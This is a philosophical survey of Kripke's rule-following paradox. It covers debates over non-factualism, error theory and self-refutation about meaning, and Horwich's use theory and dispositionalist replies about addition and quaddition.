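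The problem is real for the sceptical solution as Miller presents it. Someone who has always lived alone could not distinguish being right from seeming right, because he would assert both in the same conditions. In a community, people are entitled to assert "'125' is the correct answer to '68 + 57'" when the community is confidently inclined to answer 125. But they are entitled to assert "It seems to the community that '125' is the correct answer" in the same conditions. By the test applied to the solitary speaker, the community can't distinguish being right from seeming right either, although most people would say that a whole community could get a sum wrong.

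## Whether denying facts about meaning refutes itself

Anyone who thinks there are no facts about meaning has to use words to say so. Guardo gives the reasoning that makes this look self-refuting:

1. Somebody asserts "There are no facts about meaning."
2. People can assert something with a sentence only if the sentence means something.
3. If the sentence means something, there is at least one fact about meaning.
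4. So whoever asserts the sentence asserts something false.

Even if this is right, the sentence doesn't contradict itself. "I am not saying anything" is normally false when someone says it, but it is possible to say nothing. Guardo notes that a speaker could use "There are no meaning facts" to say something true about another possible world, such as one where nobody ever speaks. The problem is supposed to arise when people say it about their own world.

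Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, replies to a similar argument against eliminativists, philosophers who deny that words or thoughts have any content to be explained by truth and reference. According to this argument, an eliminativist who says "There are no beliefs" must believe that there are none, and so refutes herself. Devitt answers that she rejects the usual way of describing speakers, so describing her remark in that way begs the question. Premise 2 has the same fault, because it belongs to the theory of language that she wants to replace, and she can talk without accepting that theory.

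Devitt rejects eliminativism. He thinks eliminativists need another theory, one that distinguishes a remark from gibberish without mentioning content, and that nobody has come close to providing one. The lack of such a theory makes eliminativism implausible, but it doesn't make it incoherent. To show that it is incoherent, opponents need an argument whose premises eliminativists accept.

### Boghossian's contradiction

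Boghossian offered such an argument against non-factualism in 1989, and a fuller version a year later in *The Status of Content*. He put it in terms of truth conditions. The truth condition of a sentence is what has to be the case for the sentence to be true, so the truth condition of "Es regnet" is that it is raining. Boghossian takes this to be the core of what a sentence means. Non-factualists about meaning must then be non-factualists about truth conditions too, and say that "'Es regnet' has the truth condition that it is raining" doesn't state a fact. The argument, which follows the reconstruction by Miraglia (1995), in *A Note on Truth, Deflationism and Irrealism*, runs like this:

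1. The phrase "has the truth condition that p" does not name a property of sentences.
2. Sentences of the form "S has the truth condition that p" have no truth conditions themselves.
3. Whether a sentence is true depends on its truth condition and on the world. If one of these is not a factual matter, whether the sentence is true is not a factual matter either.
4. So, from 1 and 3, "true" does not name a property, which is what deflationists say.
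5. If deflationists are right about truth, every meaningful declarative sentence has a truth condition.
6. So, from 2 and 5, deflationists are wrong about truth, and "true" does name a property.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The first two lines apply Boghossian's account of non-factualism to meaning. Line 5 rests on the deflationist idea that calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it. On this view, if people can assert a sentence, they can also call it true, and people can assert "Jones means addition by '+'".

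Boyd objects that "truth condition" has different senses in lines 2 and 5. In line 5, a sentence has a truth condition if the disquotational schema applies to it. "Jones means addition by '+'" passes this test, because it is true if and only if Jones means addition by '+'. In line 2, the non-factualist denies that the sentence has a truth condition in the much stronger sense of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which requires a possible fact for the sentence to correspond to. A sentence could have a truth condition in the weak sense but not in the strong sense, unless the schema's applying to it guarantees that there is such a possible fact. Boyd finds no argument for this guarantee in Boghossian.

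Miraglia finds the same ambiguity and asks what non-factualists are denying when they say that a sentence has no truth condition in the strong sense. Boghossian thinks they need a robust theory of truth to make sense of this. Miraglia tests the idea by imagining a correspondence theorist who can detect every property there is. This person finds no wrongness, so no fact corresponds to "Lying is wrong". He also finds no winged horses, and he concludes that sentences about them are false, not that they serve some purpose other than stating facts. Finding that something is missing doesn't settle whether he should treat "Lying is wrong" in the same way. To decide, he has to find out what people use the sentence for, and a deflationist can do that equally well. If Miraglia is right, the distinction between factual and non-factual sentences doesn't depend on a theory of truth, and line 2 doesn't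 commit anyone to a robust one.

A simpler objection is to line 6. In *Transcending Transcendentalism*, Devitt and Rey (1991) accept that a philosopher who says that some sentences lack truth conditions must have robust truth in mind. It doesn't follow that the word "true" names a property. An atheist who says that nothing is divine uses "divine" in its full religious sense without being committed to a property of divinity. Similarly, the non-factualist can say that nothing is robustly true without admitting that robust truth exists.

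Devitt himself objects to lines 1 and 2, because someone who has given up explaining meaning by truth would not use truth conditions to say what is special about meaning ascriptions. He gives the example of A. J. Ayer, who explained the meaning of factual sentences by how people could verify them. On Ayer's view, "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" has a verifiable part, that you stole the money, and a part that only expresses disapproval. Ayer could therefore separate the two parts without a theory of truth conditions. A non-factualist about meaning could do something similar, but would again need a general account of how factual sentences work and a reason to think that meaning ascriptions work differently.

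### What it costs to escape

Crispin Wright, whom Boghossian credits with the principle in line 3, criticizes the argument. In *Eliminative Materialism*, Wright (1993) accepts both halves of the argument but denies that they conflict. He suggests that non-factualists use two words where Boghossian uses one: "true" for statements that get some real matter of fact right, and "correct" for other statements that meet the ordinary standards for asserting them. "Snow is white" may then be true, while "Jones means addition by '+'" is at best correct.

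In these terms, according to line 6, being true is more than being correct, and according to line 4, a statement such as "'Snow is white' is true" is itself only correct. The two lines contradict each other only if it has to be a matter of fact which statements are true and which are merely correct. Wright points out that the non-factualist already has a reason to deny this, because which group a statement belongs to depends on its kind of content, and the non-factualist holds that questions about content are not factual.

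Boghossian had ruled out this reply by insisting that "true" has only one sense. Wright thinks that all non-factualists, even those about morals or jokes, should reject this restriction. Someone who thinks that moral statements don't state facts must still admit that people call some of them true, and so needs a second notion of truth for statements that do state facts.

The reply works, but it has the awkward consequence that non-factualism, by its own account, can be correct but not true. This is because "Meaning ascriptions do not state facts" is itself a claim about what kind of content some sentences have. Wright suspects that merely correct opinions lack a certain force, as opinions about what is funny do. Two people can disagree about a joke without either of them having missed anything. If non-factualism has the same status, someone who hears every argument for it, however good, and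 isn't persuaded may not have missed anything either.

Butler (2019), in *The Tenability of Meaning Irrealism*, offers a different reply. Butler allows that truth is a robust property but says that all the facts about it are negative, since no sentence has the meaning it would need to be true. This is consistent with line 6, which requires that there be a property of truth but not that anything have it. But it implies that the sentence "No sentence is true" isn't true, even though things are just as it seems to say. Butler admits that this position is hard to maintain. Wright's version is easier to accept, because it at least leaves the non-factualist with something correct to say.

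### Whether non-factualism spreads

The principle in line 3 first appeared in a different argument, which Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, directed at Kripke's sceptical solution. Boyd reconstructs it in this way:

1. According to the sceptical solution, meaning ascriptions do not state facts but project speakers' attitudes.
2. If meaning ascriptions do not state facts, then neither does any statement that something is true.
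3. So, according to the sceptical solution, it is never a factual matter whether a statement is true.
4. That is incoherent.
5. So the sceptical solution is incoherent.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Whether "The bank is closed" is true depends on what "bank" means and on whether the business or riverside it refers to is closed. Wright compares this to whether an exhibition is worth a visit. If that depends partly on how well the exhibits are presented, and good presentation is not an entirely factual matter, then whether the exhibition is worth a visit is not entirely factual either. Similarly, if there is no fact about what a sentence means, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether it is true.

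This applies to every statement, including the non-factualist's own. Non-factualism was meant to show that meaning ascriptions, unlike sentences about tables and the weather, do not state facts. If it extends to all sentences, that contrast disappears, and the non-factualist's claim does not state a fact either.

Boyd denies premise 2. Kripke's Wittgenstein is a deflationist, and Boyd says that for a deflationist nothing really determines whether a statement is true, because truth has no nature. On this view, the lack of facts about meaning can't carry over to truth. This argument seems incomplete, because deflationists still need to explain how a sentence's truth varies with its meaning, even if they think truth has no underlying nature. They can hardly deny that "Snow is white" would be false if English speakers used "white" for the colour of coal.

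Boyd's other reply is better. It addresses Boghossian's own argument that non-factualism about meaning spreads to every sentence. Boghossian argues that if no meaning ascription has a truth condition in the strong sense, then no statement about a sentence's truth condition has one either, and so no sentence does. Boyd accepts this reasoning but points out that its conclusion is already part of the sceptical solution, because Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the *Tractatus* picture for every sentence. The argument would damage that position only if it proved that no sentence states a fact, and Boyd sees no reason why a sentence without a *Tractatus* truth condition can't state one. "Lou weighs less than a ton" may state a fact about Lou even if "Lou means addition by 'plus'" does not.

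This reply requires a distinction between stating a fact and doing something else, and that distinction can't be reducible to truth conditions. Boyd gives examples of it but no further account. Until someone provides one, neither side can show whether non-factualism spreads. By 1993 Wright had become more cautious, calling the spread a suspicion that was "hard to clinch". Minimal factualists avoid the problem because they don't deny that meaning ascriptions state facts.

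### False but useful

An error theorist treats meaning ascriptions the way most people treat statements about ghosts, as failed descriptions. Boyd rejects this option in a sentence, on the ground that it implies that we never mean anything and so undermines itself. A compact version of Boghossian's argument for a similar conclusion appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*, a review of his collected papers:

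1. According to the error theory, all sentences of the form "S has truth condition p" are false.
2. A sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition.
3. So these sentences have truth conditions.
4. But the error theory says that no sentence has a truth condition.

Devitt answers by asking which notion of truth each line uses. The error theorist thinks that no sentence has *robust* truth conditions. She can express this by saying that every sentence of the form "S has robust truth condition p" is false in the *deflationary* sense. Calling such a sentence false in that sense only denies that S has robust truth condition p, so her claim doesn't require any sentence to have robust truth conditions. Devitt and Rey report that Boghossian conceded the point in his reply.

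This answer gives the error theorist less than she wanted because, as Devitt himself stresses, calling sentences false in the deflationary sense doesn't explain what is wrong with them. She wanted to show that a whole class of sentences fails to do what it is supposed to do. For that, she again needs a theory of language that doesn't rely on truth conditions. In such a theory, the defect might be that the sentences are disconfirmed, or that they are in some other way worse than the sentences of a good science.

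An error theorist about meaning also has to say what people should do with the sentences she considers false. If "Hemi means addition by '+'" is no better than "Hemi means quaddition by '+'", people might as well stop saying either. Most error theorists about other subjects avoid giving up so much by arguing that a false statement may be worth making if it meets some standard other than truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives an example from J. L. Mackie, in which two soldiers are guarding their posts. Each would be better off running away, whatever the other did, but both would do better if they both stayed than if they both ran. Mackie thinks it is false that a soldier ought to stay at his post regardless of what he wants. But if both soldiers accept that claim, the best outcome for the group becomes more likely. Hartry Field similarly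 holds that there are no numbers, but that talking as if there were makes it easier to draw conclusions about other things.

Butler takes from Miller an argument that error theorists about meaning can't follow these examples:

1. If meaning ascriptions are false but worth keeping, some of them must meet a standard other than truth, and others must fail to meet it.
2. If there is such a standard, there are facts about which ascriptions comply with it, including ascriptions that nobody has yet made.
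3. The sceptic's argument rules out facts about what complies with any standard, not just facts about meaning.
4. So someone who accepts that argument can't say that meaning ascriptions are false but worth keeping.

Premise 3 looks right. The sceptic asked what made 125 and not 5 the answer that fitted Jones's past use of '+', and he could ask the same question about a standard of usefulness. Mackie doesn't have this problem, because he was sceptical about morality and not about rules in general. An eliminativist like the one Devitt discusses may not have it either. She might reject content because science has no place for it, and then she needn't accept the sceptic's argument.

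Premise 1 is more doubtful. The soldiers' belief helps them because of its effects, and it would have those effects whether or not there was a rule about when to hold it. Likewise, people who say that Hemi means addition may lend him money more readily and get it back more often. An error theorist can point to these effects without claiming that anybody has complied with a standard. But she can't say that someone who ascribes quaddition to Hemi has made a mistake, even by the standard of usefulness. She can say only that such remarks have tended to have bad results. This gives people a reason to continue the practice, but it leaves out how they correct one another.

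### The regress of correctness conditions

Non-factualists face the same problem, although they don't call meaning ascriptions false. They need to say what job these sentences do instead of stating facts, and a sentence can do a job well or badly. Butler imagines Aroha saying "Hemi means addition by '+'". Suppose the sentence's job is to accept Hemi into Aroha's community as a user of the plus sign. Then Aroha is correct to say it if she intends to accept him, and incorrect if she doesn't.

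The sceptic can now apply his argument to Aroha. Suppose she has accepted dozens of people whose sums agreed with hers, and none of them was called Hemi. Her record fits the policy of saying that people mean addition when their sums agree with hers. It also fits the policy of saying this unless the person is called Hemi, and then saying that the person doesn't mean addition. If Aroha says that she never had any such exception in mind, the sceptic can answer, as he did about Jones and 68 + 57, that she never had this case in mind at all.

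Wright made the point in 1984 about the assertibility conditions in Kripke's sceptical solution. In Boyd's reconstruction, with Aroha as the speaker, it goes as follows:

1. If Aroha has used "Hemi means addition by '+'" with certain assertibility conditions, then something in her past behaviour or thoughts makes this true.
2. Nothing in her past behaviour or thoughts does so, because all of it fits other conditions as well.
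3. So it isn't true that Aroha has used the sentence with any particular assertibility conditions.

The same applies to every speaker and every sentence. Wright concludes that the sceptical solution fails and that nobody can limit the consequences of the sceptic's argument once it is accepted.

Kripke's Wittgenstein can't reject premise 2, since it is the sceptic's own argument with "assertibility condition" in place of "meaning". Boyd therefore rejects premise 1. He says that a statement about which assertibility conditions Aroha attaches to a sentence is a kind of meaning ascription, so the sceptical solution can treat it like the others. The statement doesn't state a fact about Aroha or need one to make it true. Other people can assert it when she uses the sentence as they do.

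So far this is consistent, and it shows that the regress doesn't refute a non-factualist who is willing to accept it. But Boyd makes an exception for "This expression is warranted in these conditions", which he thinks does state a fact, because the sceptical solution is meant to be an objective account of how language works. The sceptic's argument seems to apply to this statement too. If nothing about Aroha settles which conditions she goes by, and nothing about her neighbours settles which conditions they go by, it is unclear what could settle which conditions warrant the expression in the language they share. Boyd could drop this exception. The sceptical solution would then be non-factual at every level, including its account of itself, which is the conclusion Wright's other argument was heading towards.

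The regress also creates a problem in a dispute between non-factualists. Miller used Wright's argument against George Wilson, who thought that meaning ascriptions might report how well a speaker's use fits the community's standards. Boyd points out that the argument counts against Wilson only if it shows that there are no truths about assertibility conditions, and in that case it also defeats Miller's own reading of Kripke, because both readings rely on such conditions.

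Butler draws the most drastic conclusion, that there is no value in talking at all unless someone finds a fact that answers the sceptic. Butler thinks that non-factualism is consistent, but that without correctness a non-factualist can't explain why anyone should go on ascribing meanings, and that the same reasoning applies to talk about everything else. This goes too far, for the reason that applied to Mackie's soldiers. Shouting "Fire!" gets people out of a burning building, and it would be valuable for that reason even if no fact settled when it was correct to shout it. Butler does show that a non-factualist who wants correctness as well as good effects needs a source for it, and that giving meaning ascriptions a new function doesn't provide one.

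### Declining to deny

All of these difficulties begin when a philosopher proposes a theory of what meaning ascriptions fail to do. Price (2014), in *Representationalism Revisited*, suggests not making the denial at all. He agrees with Boghossian that something is wrong with saying that semantic words such as "refers" and "true" fail to refer to anything. A philosopher who says this in earnest has to use "refer" for a substantial relation between words and things, and so relies on vocabulary that is supposed to be empty. But a deflationist can leave semantic words out of her theory of language and make no claim about whether they refer to anything.

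Price asks what people do with talk of meaning, truth or value, and how they came to talk in those ways. He calls this an anthropological question. An anthropologist can explain why people say "bless you" after a sneeze without deciding whether anyone is actually blessed. In the same way, Price can explain why it helps shoppers and lenders to say that a person means addition, without claiming that no fact corresponds to what they say. Outside the theory, he can call their statements true whenever he would make them himself.

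This differs from Devitt's defence of the eliminativist, who does make a denial. Devitt and Rey think she can do so without refuting herself, whether she talks about the world or about words. On their view, "Nothing has truth-conditional content" is no more paradoxical than "There are no gods", and she can add that the phrase "has robust truth conditions" does not refer, in the robust sense, to any property. Price finds no circularity in the first denial, but he does in the second, because it is about whether semantic words refer. He also doubts that philosophers can keep to questions about the things themselves once somebody has asked what the words are for. To set that question aside, they have to argue that the words do stand for something, which brings reference back in.

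Price also raises a difficulty for believers in semantic facts. Suppose one philosopher says that "refers" refers to a certain causal relation between words and things, and another says it refers to a different relation. They seem to disagree, as people once did about whether "light" referred to particles or waves. But each uses "refers" for the relation she favours. The first is saying that "refers" stands in the causal relation to that causal relation, and the second is saying that it stands in her own preferred relation to that preferred relation. Both statements could be true, so finding that each philosopher is right in her own terms wouldn't show which relation reference is. The circularity that Price finds in denying that semantic words refer is therefore also a problem for people trying to find out what those words refer to.

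Devitt and Rey ask how anyone could establish something as substantial as the existence of content just by showing that denying it is inconsistent, without evidence that robust truth can be explained or is needed to explain anything else. Even a flawless proof that nobody can consistently deny facts about meaning would do little to support any particular theory of meaning, because it would not show what makes it a fact that Jones means addition and not quaddition. The candidates that Kripke rejected would still have the faults he found in them. The one possible exception is the proposal that meaning addition is a primitive state, which Kripke found mysterious, because people may have to accept a mystery that they can't coherently deny.

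The arguments show what problems a denial of facts about meaning creates, but none of them produces a contradiction that a careful non-factualist or error theorist has to accept. A non-factualist who takes Wright's way out can't claim that her view is true in the sense that matters most to her. An error theorist has to replace truth conditions with something that nobody has yet worked out. Someone who reaches either view through the sceptic's argument also has to explain how any use of words can be correct.

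Price avoids the first of these problems, because he makes no denial whose status he must defend, but he doesn't avoid the others so easily. If his account of what people do with meaning ascriptions includes which uses are correct, the sceptic can ask about Aroha and Hemi again, and if it leaves this out, it doesn't yet allow for mistakes. His critics Diego Lawler and Eleonora Orlando also doubt that he can do without reference. They argue that accounts based on use do badly with names, words for natural kinds, and words such as "I" and "here", because what these words contribute to a sentence seems to depend on which thing, person or place they pick out. Price accepts that deflationists have to show that a theory of language can manage without substantial relations between words and the world, which he calls a large issue.

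## A use theory on which statements about meaning are true

The philosopher Paul Horwich agrees with Kripke that nobody could read off from Jones's use of '+' which function it stands for. But in *A Straight Solution to Kripke's Sceptical Paradox*, a chapter of his book *Meaning*, Horwich (1998) argues that facts about meaning don't have to be readable from use in this way, and that Kripke simply assumed they did. Without that assumption, we can accept that there are ordinary empirical facts about what words mean. On this view, "'+' means addition" is true, and the sign means addition because of how people use it.

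### A law for each word

Horwich needed a theory of this kind because he is a deflationist about truth, a view he defends in *Truth* (1998). One objection he considers there starts from Davidson's idea that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true. A learner would then need the concept of truth before she could understand "Snow is white", so the disquotational schema could not give her that concept. She would face something like "a single equation and two unknowns". A deflationist therefore has to explain meaning without using truth.

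Horwich (2013), in *Naturalism, deflationism and the relative priority of language and metaphysics*, adds a causal argument. What words mean influences what people say. But if trivial schemas are all there is to truth and reference, these notions are unsuitable for causal explanation, so meaning must consist in something else, such as basic habits of using words.

Devitt quotes the central claim of *Meaning*, which is that a word's meaning comes from "whatever best explains the word's overall deployment". Horwich's later book *Reflections on Meaning* (2005) describes what this explanatory property looks like. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, an article that goes on to apply the theory to chatbots, reproduce his definition. The property is an idealised law under which the relevant experts regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain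 circumstances, given what some other words mean. Horwich calls this an acceptance property. Speaks (2008), in *Horwich's use theory of meaning*, lists some of his examples:

| Word | What people are disposed to accept |
|---|---|
| "red" | "That is red", when they have the sort of visual experience that a red surface normally causes |
| "true" | Every sentence of the form "'p' is true if and only if p", at least provisionally |
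| "and" | The step from "p" and "q" to "p and q", and the steps back |
| "water" | "Something is water if and only if it has the underlying nature of the stuff in our seas and rivers" |

To accept a sentence is, roughly, to hold it true, so explaining meaning through acceptance seems to rely on truth. Janović and Babič explain that Horwich instead describes acceptance in physical, behavioural and psychological terms. For example, a woman who accepts "The bridge is unsafe" takes another road, and if she learns that the school bus crosses the bridge, she telephones the school. The law is idealised, like the gas laws. It describes what people would do if tiredness, misreading and jokes did not interfere.

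One law probably can't explain everything people do with a word. In a review of *Reflections on Meaning*, Macarthur (2007) points out that people call things red in the dark, and call ink red even when it looks black in the bottle. They may also say "That is red" of a stolen car that the thieves have painted green. He doubts that the law for "red" explains these uses, even when combined with facts about the context. Horwich could appeal to the speakers' other beliefs, such as what the ink will look like on paper, but then it is hard to tell which of their habits belong to the meaning of "red" and which to their knowledge of ink. Arithmetic is an easier case for Horwich, because the uses of '+' depend on one another much more closely.

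### A law for '+'

Speaks considers a law under which people accept "x + y = z" if and only if "z" stands for the sum of x and y. He asks what makes this the law, and not a similar one with "quum" in place of "sum". The law also has the wrong form for Horwich, since "stands for" is a semantic term and he wants to describe use without any. He needs a law about which strings of signs people accept. The equations that logicians use to define addition provide a candidate:

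n + 0 = n
n + (the number after m) = the number after (n + m)

Under this law, people accept sentences of these two forms without further argument, and their other uses of '+' follow from this and their ability to count. Someone who accepts "2 + 0 = 2" goes on to accept "2 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 4". Starting from "68 + 0 = 68", she would reach "68 + 57 = 125" in fifty-seven steps. The law also covers the habits of people who have never seen the equations, which is most people. For example, a child who knows that 7 + 5 is 12 will object if somebody tells her that 7 + 6 is also 12.

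Kripke rejected the idea that Jones had given himself a rule, because the sceptic could reinterpret the words of the rule. Horwich's law avoids this objection. It describes what Jones accepts, as Kepler's laws describe the orbits of planets, so Jones needn't interpret it or even know it. It also excludes quaddition in its original form, because 56 quus 56 is 112 and 56 quus 57 is 5, but Jones would not accept 5 as the number after 112.

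The truth of the meaning ascription then follows:

1. A certain law governs the use of "plus" in English.
2. For an expression to mean addition is for that law to govern its use.
3. The same law governs '+' in school arithmetic.
4. So '+' means addition.
5. So, by the disquotational schema, "'+' means addition" is true.

Line 2 is an empirical hypothesis, like the claim that water is H2O, so it need not be obvious to anyone. The same reasoning applies to Jones if he uses the sign in a way close enough to his community's. As Janović and Babič stress, he needs no particular feeling, image or other inner state when he uses it.

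Horwich accepts the minimal factualist's notion of a fact but gives a substantial account of what meaning consists in. Macarthur therefore objects to Horwich calling this a deflationary theory of meaning. He argues that Newton's theory of gravity is also compatible with deflationism about truth, and nobody would call it a deflationary theory of gravity.

A theory that reduces meaning to use may have trouble explaining use by meaning. Katzav (2004), in *Horwich on Meaning and Use*, objects that if meanings were made up of dispositions to accept sentences, they would not explain how people use words. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, makes a related argument against identifying meaning with dispositions. In his example, Jones is disposed to answer a sum with 125 partly because he means addition by '+'. If meaning addition were that disposition, the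 disposition would have to help explain itself.

Horwich has a partial answer, because on his theory one small group of habits explains the rest. Jones's acceptance of the two equations can explain why he is disposed to answer 125, but not why he accepts the equations. Horwich must explain that some other way, perhaps by Jones's schooling. Horwich has to give up the natural-sounding explanation that Jones accepts "68 + 0 = 68" because of what he means by '+'.

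### From what a word means to when it is correct

The sceptic wanted a fact that would make 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one. Horwich first settles what the sign means and then derives its correct use from a schema:

If w means F, then w is true of exactly the fs.

So if "horse" means *horse*, it is true of all horses, wherever they are, and of nothing else. Since '+' relates three numbers, it needs a slightly longer version:

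If w means addition, then w is true of x, y and z, in that order, exactly when z is the sum of x and y.

We know that '+' means addition and that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It follows that '+' is true of 68, 57 and 125, but not of 68, 57 and 5. The sceptic never disputed the arithmetical premise, and the derivation doesn't require Jones to have settled this sum in advance.

Vignolo (2008), in *Horwich and Miller on Dispositionalist Theories of Meaning*, sets out the argument that Horwich is resisting:

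1. Whatever constitutes the meaning of an expression must determine what the expression applies to.
2. Facts about how speakers are disposed to use the expression do not determine this.
3. So those facts do not constitute its meaning.

Horwich replies that "determine" has two senses. In the weak sense, meaning determines application if any two words with the same meaning apply to the same things. In the strong sense, we must also be able to work out what a word applies to from a description of its use. He accepts the first premise only in the weak sense, but Kripke's arguments support the second only in the strong sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

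To work out what '+' applies to from Jones's habits, we would need a relation between those habits and the addition function that we could describe without words such as "refers". Horwich agrees with Kripke that the use of the sign provides no such relation, but he denies that '+' needs one to mean addition. "'+' means addition" relates a sign to a function, but the fact that makes the sign mean addition need not relate anything to that function. Horwich calls the assumption that it must the constitution fallacy. A comparison with water makes his point plausible. "The liquid in this glass belongs to the kind water" relates a liquid to a kind. The liquid belongs to that kind because it consists of H2O molecules, and chemists don't also look for a relation between the molecules and the kind.

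Vignolo thinks that Horwich's reply succeeds for a slightly different reason. Horwich explains a word's meaning first and derives from it what the word applies to, so he doesn't have to show that speakers' finite dispositions determine addition, with its infinitely many answers. A philosopher who held that what a word applies to is part of what constitutes its meaning would have to show this and would fail, even if she agreed that nobody can analyse truth or reference. Deflationists have to explain meaning first anyway. They explain the truth of "La neige est blanche" by translating it as "Snow is white", and they can't say what makes the translation correct unless they already have an account of meaning.

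### The meaning of "means"

The theory should also apply to the word "means", since it too has a meaning. Horwich's law for "true" is a good model because it consists in accepting the instances of a schema. Under a similar law for "means", people would accept sentences such as "'Horse' means *horse*" about their own words, and would accept "'Cheval' means *horse*" when they find that other speakers use "cheval" as they use "horse". On this account, "'Signifie' means *means*" is true because French speakers use "signifie" largely as English speakers use "means".

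This removes any need for a special kind of fact at each higher level. If "'+' means addition" has a meaning, the laws for the words in it explain why. The same holds for the sentence that gives its meaning, and for the next one. The explanation isn't circular, because the law for "means" describes which sentences containing that word people accept, and so mentions the word without using it. Horwich can also apply the theory to his own statements of it, whereas Wright's non-factualist could call her view correct but not true.

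The sceptic can still suggest that "means" has always stood for some other relation that differs from meaning only in ascriptions nobody has considered. Horwich would have to answer as he does for "+", so his account of "means" is exactly as secure as his account of "plus".

### People who never carry

Kripke objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Ruth never carries when she adds. For 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18 and writes down the 8. She then adds 1 and 1 and answers 28.

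| Sum | Correct answer | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 13 | 25 | 25 |
| 19 + 10 | 29 | 29 |
| 19 + 11 | 30 | 20 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 28 |

We would normally say that Ruth means addition by '+' and gets some sums wrong. But according to a simple dispositional theory, people mean addition by '+' if and only if they are disposed to answer with the sum, so Ruth would not mean addition. If she means whatever function her answers fit, 28 is the right answer for her and she never makes a mistake.

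The dispositionalist could consider only the answers Ruth would give in ideal conditions. Kripke replies that she might make the same mistakes when she was well rested and in a pleasant, tidy room. Boghossian adds that no single set of conditions is ideal for everyone who can mean addition. Jabba the Hutt from *Star Wars*, for example, might add best with too little sleep and a lot of noise.

Horwich needs the law that best explains Ruth's whole use of '+', including what she does about her mistakes. He doesn't need conditions in which she is always right. Perhaps the two equations govern her use and she has learned a bad method for written sums, or perhaps '+' is her sign for adding each column separately. To find out, we could show her that she gives 29 for 19 + 10 but only 20 for 19 + 11, and ask her to count two bags of 19 apples. If she gets 38 and starts looking for an error in her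 written work, the equations explain her behaviour better. If she sees no conflict, even after long discussion, it is much less clear that she means addition. These verdicts seem right, and we can reach them without assuming what '+' means to her.

Ruth might also leave difficult sums to people who know more arithmetic, which is why Horwich's definition mentions experts. Speaks asks what it is to defer in this way. If Ruth defers by intending to use '+' with its usual meaning, the theory relies on an intention whose content also needs explaining. Such an intention isn't enough anyway, since nobody learns a German word just by intending to use it as Germans do. It seems better to say that Ruth defers if she is disposed to change her answers when a teacher corrects her. Boghossian allows that dispositions to check and revise answers might help with the problem of error, but he doesn't think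 they help with very large numbers, because experts also have finite lives.

### Numbers too large for anyone

Kripke's sceptic can adapt quaddition so that it agrees with addition for every number a human being could grasp and gives 5 for larger ones. Boghossian calls such functions quus-like and the larger numbers inaccessible. Every answer that Jones has given or could give fits addition and a quus-like function equally well. The two equations do not rule out the quus-like function either, because the first instance that would rule it out contains a number too large for anyone to grasp.

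Simon Blackburn replied that finite things can have infinitely many dispositions. A glass, for example, is disposed to break if struck at any of infinitely many points or angles. Boghossian agrees, but he thinks Jones's case is different. The glass would break in each of those cases without first having to change, but Jones would die before he could grasp a request to add two inaccessible numbers.

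C. B. Martin and John Heil answered that a disposition can exist without being manifested. In an example from David Lewis, a sorcerer will make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone drops it. The glass is fragile even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Following Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird, Boghossian objects that the sorcerer is external to the glass, while Jones's limits are internal to Jones.

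Someone could instead say that Jones would give the sum if he had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke thought we have no idea what Jones would do then, since he might go mad or start to quadd. As Boghossian points out, this shows only that we don't know whether the claim is true. Boghossian's own objection is that what Jones would do with greater abilities shows little about the dispositions he actually has. For example, a Volkswagen Golf isn't disposed to overtake a Bentley merely because it would do so if it were as powerful as a Ferrari.

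A more promising approach is to break the sum into steps. *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (Warren 2020) defends dispositionalism by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. To add on paper, Jones has to respond only to two digits and a carried 0 or 1 in each column. That makes 200 possible cases, and he is disposed to respond correctly in all of them. He would need the same simple dispositions for the trillionth column as for the third. An argument in *Kripkenstein's Monster* (Lawson 2025) supports this approach. It holds that a rule must be able to guide people in indefinitely many cases, but that they only need to be able to carry out a process that leads to the answer in each new case, not to have infinitely many answers in their minds.

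Boghossian had already discussed a similar idea, comparing Jones to a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose table of rules is separate from the tape that holds its data. Perhaps part of Jones's brain contains the rule for adding, and only his memory and lifespan limit the numbers he can apply it to. Boghossian replies that this part of the brain will wear out too, so we still need to know what makes addition the rule it follows.

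He illustrates the difficulty with Edward Stabler's example of a wire that carries electrical pulses. We can treat the wire as computing the function that gives back whatever number it receives. If it breaks after 57 pulses, most people would say that it has stopped working properly, but if an engineer had wanted a wire that broke at that point, it would have worked perfectly. As with Kripke's adding machine, what the wire computes depends partly on its designer's intentions. Nobody designed Jones, and evolution would hardly have favoured one method over another for sums that no human could do.

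The step-by-step account has a milder version of the same problem. Jones has all 200 dispositions, but he would not keep using them to the end of an enormous sum. They fit both the procedure of continuing to the last column and the procedure of stopping at some column he could never reach and answering 5. But the second procedure contains an extra instruction that corresponds to nothing in Jones. This suggests that we should instead ask which procedure best explains what he does.

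### Whether the law already assumes addition

For Horwich, what Jones means by '+' depends on which ideal law best explains Jones's use of it. A law with a cut-off at some inaccessible number would explain that use no better than the same law without one. Kripke said that simplicity could help us choose between hypotheses about a fact but couldn't supply the fact. For Horwich, however, simplicity is part of what makes one explanation better than another, so it helps determine the fact itself.

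This approach also makes it less important that the limits are internal to Jones. Real gases depart from the ideal gas law because their own molecules take up space and attract one another, but the law still helps explain how gases behave.

But Horwich has to state the law in words. When we say that it covers every sentence of the form "n + (the number after m) = the number after (n + m)", we rely on our phrase "the number after" to cover numbers that nobody can reach. Boghossian says that his argument applies equally to that concept and to addition. Horwich's definition lets the law for one word assume the meanings of others, but this can't continue indefinitely. The schema for correctness doesn't help, because people whose word "plus" stood for a quus-like function would also agree that "plus" is true of x, y and z exactly when x plus y is z.

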